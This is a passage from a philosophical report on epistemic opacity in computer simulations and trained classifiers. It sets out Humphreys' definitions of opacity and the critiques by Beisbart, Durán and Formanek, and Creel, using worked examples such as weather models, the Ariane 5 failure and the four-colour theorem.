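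The argument from the number of steps also applies to trained classifiers. If a classifier uses a billion multiplications to label one photograph, a person checking one a second would need almost 32 years. Even then, the person might not understand why the classifier chose its label, which is what most people want to know. Koskinen describes a printed patch by Brown and colleagues that makes classifiers label a scene "toaster" whatever else is in it. Checking every multiplication would show that the arithmetic was correct, but might not show why the patch worked. Programmers decide which number in a weather simulation stands for the pressure in a given cell, but nobody decides what most of the numbers in a trained classifier stand for.

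Ratti writes in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys later described neural networks as having "representational opacity", meaning that the networks build their own internal representations and people often lack a method for working out what these refer to. Ratti thinks Humphreys was too pessimistic about what this means for science, because researchers still control other important parts of the system.

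The difference also matters for Koskinen's argument. If unexamined steps were enough to undermine trust, ordinary simulations would have undermined it long before machine learning. The makers of a weather model can't answer for every operation, but they can at least answer for its equations and their own choices. Koskinen's worry is strongest where a tool's makers have in effect left such choices to machine learning.

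Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, applies the altered definition, which includes a deadline, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Schliesser calls this "Humphreys opacity" and extends it to social and natural processes as well as computational ones.

Whether a simulation counts as opaque can depend on the deadline for checking it. A million people could check the simulation of 10¹² operations in 12 days, but a forecaster who must issue tomorrow's weather warning tonight cannot wait for them. For the forecaster, the simulation has Humphreys opacity even if it is not essentially opaque to a group that size. Humphreys was also interested in time, though he applied the deadline to the computer's result and not to the checking.

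Schliesser also leaves open where the limit comes from. In the March essay, he calls the ignorance "pragmatic in character", meaning that one could weigh the benefit of the output against what it would take to follow the steps, but he allows that it may sometimes be "ontological", or due to the way things are. In the June essay, he sets the question aside. Humphreys' stronger definition, by contrast, requires the obstacle to lie in the agent's nature. Humphreys opacity is therefore more than simple ignorance, since the agent cannot follow the steps in time, but it need not be essential, since more money or a later deadline might remove it.

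Language models fit the altered definition well. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind a model's output in real time, and that it is not obvious they could always do so afterwards. The March essay gives the example of AI systems that solve mathematical problems in ways nobody can retrace. But the search that produced a proof may be opaque to every mathematician while the finished proof is short enough for one of them to check line by line.

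## What counts as knowing, and which elements are relevant

So far, this report has assumed that knowing a step means knowing its result and knowing that the result is correct, and that every step is relevant. Humphreys' definitions include neither assumption and leave "know" and "epistemically relevant" unexplained. Beisbart objects that this makes it unclear which processes are opaque.

### Four ways to know an addition

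According to Beisbart, knowing an element might require knowing that it exists, what it does in the computation, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct.

Suppose a weather simulation adds 0.3 to the air pressure in one cell, raising it from 1,012.4 to 1,012.7. The simulation performs 10¹² such operations. Its programmer knows the code but has not looked at the stored results.

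| Knowing an element means knowing | Does the programmer know this addition? | Could one person know all 10¹²? |
|---|---|---|
| that it exists | Yes | Yes, from the code |
| what it does | Yes | Yes, from the code |
| its inputs and output | Not without looking them up | No, life is too short |
| that its result is correct | Not without checking it | No, if each needs its own check |

A few lines of code can make a computer repeat an addition in every cell at every time step. The programmer can therefore know that all the additions exist, and what they do, without going through them. If knowing requires no more than that, the simulation is not opaque to the programmer. Knowing the values is different, because a person has to read them one at a time.

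It is harder to say whether anyone can know that every step is correct. If knowing requires redoing each addition, nobody can know that all of them are correct. But someone who knows that the processor adds reliably has a good reason to believe every sum without looking at any. Humphreys seems to want the strict reading, since he wrote that no human can "examine and justify" every element. His argument from the number of steps needs either that reading or the one about inputs and outputs.

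### Relevant to what?

Humphreys hinted at what makes an element relevant with two examples. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a step to be convinced of the theorem, while another finds it so trivial that the proof could omit it. Philosophers have also long disputed whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to know that it shows them something real. Humphreys added in a footnote that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process.

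These remarks do not fit together well. According to the footnote, relevance depends on the process, as in the earlier notation R(P). In the proof example it also depends on the reader, so the set should be written R(P, X). The instrument example is awkward for Humphreys, because if astronomers can trust a telescope without knowing how it works, the inner steps of a computation may not be relevant to its users either.

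Beisbart thinks the kind of process cannot determine which elements are relevant, because people study the same process with different aims. A forecaster running a weather simulation wants to know whether it will rain. An engineer might use the same run to find a faulty memory chip, and would care about single digits that make no difference to the forecast.

One could answer that "relevant" means relevant to X's own aims. Beisbart points out that this has an odd result for someone who doesn't care about the weather. No step of the forecast matters to any of this person's aims, so R(P, X) is empty. It therefore contains nothing the person does not know, and the simulation is not opaque to them, just as it would not be opaque to an expert who had checked everything.

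The oddity disappears if we specify the purpose separately from the agent, and ask whether a process is opaque to X for that purpose, such as confirming the forecast. Once the purpose is stated, it is not arbitrary which elements matter for it or whether X knows them. This responds to Beisbart's worry that tying opacity to people's projects makes it a matter of arbitrary interests.

### Beisbart's dilemma

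Even with a fixed aim, there is more than one way to divide a simulation into elements. The whole run could be a single computation, or every addition could be a separate one. Beisbart uses this to construct a dilemma:

1. A simulation is opaque to a scientist only if it has relevant elements that the scientist does not know.
2. If the elements are large, such as the calculation of the whole system's state at one time, they are relevant. But they are also few, and their results appear in the output, so the scientist can know them.
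3. If the elements are small, such as single additions, there are too many to know, but they may not be relevant.
4. Therefore, however one divides the simulation, it may not be opaque.

Premise 2 relies on a loose sense of "know". A scientist can read what state the computer calculated for noon tomorrow without knowing that the calculation is correct. If knowing means checking, a large element is harder to know than a small one, because it contains millions of small ones.

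Premise 3 is harder to assess, because small elements sometimes matter a great deal. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, describes an Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4 tried to convert the rocket's horizontal velocity to a 16-bit integer, but the number was too large to fit, and this one failure was enough to destroy the rocket. The engineers could have prevented it by checking what range of numbers the software could handle, without following every conversion during a flight. So even though any small step can matter if it goes wrong, it doesn't follow that people need to know every step.

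### Durán and Formanek's repair

Durán and Formanek replace both unclear terms, starting with the elements. They argue that a process with epistemically relevant elements is more than a series of events, so we should treat it as a justification, meaning an argument from premises to a conclusion. The relevant elements are the steps of this argument. In a weather simulation, the premises are the model and today's measurements, and the conclusion is the model's forecast for tomorrow.

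Durán and Formanek then replace knowing with having access to the steps and being able to survey them. An agent may lack access to a step, for instance if the computer discards a value before anyone can read it. Or she may have access to every step but be unable to check them all. They conclude that a process is opaque to X when X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification.

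The "and" in the new definition should be an "or". Suppose a scientist has the results of all 10¹² operations on a hard drive. She has access to every step but could not survey them all in a lifetime. Read literally, the definition does not make the simulation opaque to her, though Durán and Formanek have this kind of case in mind. Their version of essential opacity avoids the mistake because it requires only that X cannot both have access to all the steps and survey them.

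The idea of surveying comes from the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, who was writing about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a list of more than 1,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must appear in any map that is a smallest counterexample. They then showed that every arrangement on the list is "reducible", meaning it cannot appear in such a map, so there is no counterexample. They needed a computer to show that the arrangements were reducible, because no human could do it in a reasonable time. Tymoczko therefore held that the proof was not surveyable.

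The philosopher Paul Teller objected that Appel and Haken did survey all the arrangements, with the help of a computer. If that counts as surveying, scientists could survey a simulation by having another program check it, and far fewer simulations would be opaque. Durán and Formanek need Tymoczko's stricter sense of surveying, in which people do the checking themselves.

Their own, much simpler example is a programmer who writes a machine-code program that displays "hello world". She already knows how the computer's circuits work, including the half-adder, which adds two binary digits. She may therefore accept the half-adder's result without going through its inner workings again. Since she can justify every other step from what she knows, the program's execution is not opaque to her. Durán and Formanek add that justifying the steps of more complex programs would take too long.

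But a large number of steps does not guarantee this. If knowing how a half-adder works justifies one addition, it also justifies a trillion. Durán and Formanek themselves mention mathematical induction, which lets mathematicians prove something about every natural number without trying each one. A programmer can reason the same way about a loop. If the values are correct before the first pass and each pass keeps them correct, they are correct after every pass. Checking this for a short program might take an afternoon, however long the program runs. It would be hopeless for a climate model that programmers have been patching for decades, but the obstacle there is the size and disorder of the code, which is closer to Newman's diagnosis than to Humphreys'.

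The repair escapes Beisbart's dilemma. Small elements are relevant because the soundness of an argument depends on its steps. A scientist no longer knows a large element just by reading its results, since surveying it means checking the arithmetic inside. As Beisbart acknowledges, nobody can check the whole simulation by hand, however one divides it.

His complaint is that opacity in this sense is nothing new. Verification means showing that a program solves its equations correctly, and modellers have long known that they can't do this by hand. They instead run the program on problems whose solutions they already know and compare the results. The complaint weakens Humphreys' claim to have found a new philosophical problem, but it doesn't make the repaired definition wrong. Frigg and Reiss had said that whether a computed answer is close enough to the true solution is a question for mathematicians.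 Durán and Formanek read opacity as a difficulty in answering that question.

### Justification without surveying

Durán and Formanek argue, against sceptics, that researchers may believe a simulation's result without surveying every step if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. Evidence that a simulation is reliable can come from verification and comparison with observations, agreement between different models, the past success of the techniques, and expert knowledge. Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*.

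Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that being right most of the time is not enough, because a rare but serious error can destroy an algorithm's claim to be reliable. Durán gives the example of a face-recognition program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but makes one terrible mistake. He replies that if the mistake does not recur when someone reruns the program, it may just be bad luck. If it does recur, people should suspend their trust in the program under the conditions that cause the mistake, such as masks over faces, or look for better indicators of reliability. Durán also relies on the scientific community to catch problems that the existing indicators miss, and admits that these measures probably won't cover every case. Much of this advice is about revising trust after an error, so it would have come too late to save the Ariane 5 rocket.

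Computational reliabilism also raises a problem for Durán and Formanek's definition. If a researcher's justification consists of tests and past successes, the computational steps are not part of it. They belong to a different justification, which nobody can survey. But if researchers don't need that second justification, Beisbart can ask again why its steps are relevant.

### Is knowledge enough?

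Beisbart argues that a simulation could be opaque even to someone who knew every step. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows all the relevant details of the computations and has checked them. Susan may still not grasp how the computations are connected. She may know that a variable is above 1 at one step and was above 0.8 at the step before, without knowing that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to tell what would have happened if one computation had gone wrong.

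The point about connections is not very convincing, because it is hard to see how Susan could check a step without noticing which earlier values went into it. But Beisbart is right that checking a calculation does not tell someone how it could have gone differently. The ten-step calculation starts from 3 and repeatedly doubles the number and subtracts 1. Someone who has checked every step knows that the result is 2,049, but may have to work through all ten steps again to find the result of starting from 4. Someone else who has checked the same steps may also notice that each one doubles the number's distance from 1. Starting from 4, that distance would begin at 3 and double ten times, so the result would be 3 × 1,024 + 1 = 3,073. The person who noticed this pattern understands the calculation better, although both know all the steps.

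This is why Beisbart's own definition of opacity is based on how difficult it is to understand, as well as to know, why an outcome has arisen. He has in mind average scientists who have built a simulation and just run it for the first time, so they already know the model and how the program implements it. He counts a method as opaque to the extent that its typical applications are opaque.

Under this definition, knowledge is fairly easy to have. When the climate model HadCM3 gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, scientists know why if they know the model, its starting conditions, and that the program solves the equations well enough. Understanding why is much harder, because they must be able to work out how the result would differ if the model treated clouds differently, or what changes would produce a rise of 0.32 metres instead.

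Scientists can often get answers by changing the model and running it again, but Beisbart thinks this takes too much computing time to make understanding easy. He cites a low-resolution version of HadCM3 that took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month. At that rate, another run from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days. A faster computer would therefore make the same simulation less opaque in Beisbart's sense, but not in Humphreys' sense, because the number of steps would be the same.

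### States, rules, code and runs

Humphreys himself later moved closer to the ordinary meaning of "opaque". In *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (2017), he and Rafael Alvarado (not Ramón Alvarado, who co-wrote the revised Stanford entry) applied the term to representations. As Beisbart quotes their definition, a transparent representation shows a system's states in a way that is open to "explicit scrutiny, analysis, interpretation, and understanding by humans", and the rules for moving between states have similar properties. A representation that fails either condition is opaque.

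The 2017 definition takes states and rules as the relevant elements, which can reverse whether a system counts as opaque. The Game of Life has simple states and rules, so it is transparent by this definition, even if a run is too long for anyone to check. A small trained classifier may be opaque because nobody can interpret its numbers, even if someone could check all its multiplications. Beisbart regards the Game of Life as opaque, so he counts this result against the definition. He also finds it unclear how to apply the definition to simulations, which involve several layers of representation. But Alvarado and Humphreys were writing about big data, so they may not have meant to replace the 2009 definitions.

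Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, divides knowledge of a computational system into three kinds:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Scientists can lose it when they keep adding quick fixes to a climate model, because the fixes may change the algorithm.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists found errors in widely used software only when they compared the results of two packages that were supposed to calculate the same thing.
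- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and data. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of a telescope on a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code.

Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. She discusses Humphreys' account under structural transparency and objects that tracing the path from one input to one output does not make a whole program transparent. This is a fair criticism of his 2004 remarks about following a process step by step, but his 2009 definition applies to a process, and the values in that process belong to a particular run.

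Her examples support Beisbart's point that relevance depends on the aim. A tool called LIME gives doctors a short list of the symptoms that most influenced a program's diagnosis. A complete record of the program's steps would be useless to the doctors, though it might help an engineer find certain faults.

### A technical term

A defender of Humphreys could say that he was introducing a technical term, not analysing the ordinary word. In physics, a person who holds a heavy box without moving it does no work on it, and nobody thinks physicists have misunderstood the word "work". Beisbart agrees that philosophers of simulation need not analyse ordinary language. But he thinks a technical sense should resemble the ordinary one, because otherwise there is little point in using the word and people will slip back into its usual meaning. His example is Imbert, who counts it as a source of opacity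 that experts from different fields often run a simulation together. In that case no single field's expertise is enough to understand the whole simulation, and this problem would remain even if the simulation had few steps.

The slip is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it does not show that Humphreys' definition is wrong. The defence also works against the case of Susan. Humphreys treated loss of understanding as a possible effect of opacity, not as part of its definition, so he could accept that Susan lacks understanding and still deny that the simulation is opaque to her. But the defence does not help with "know" and "epistemically relevant", because anyone who introduces a technical term has to explain what it means.
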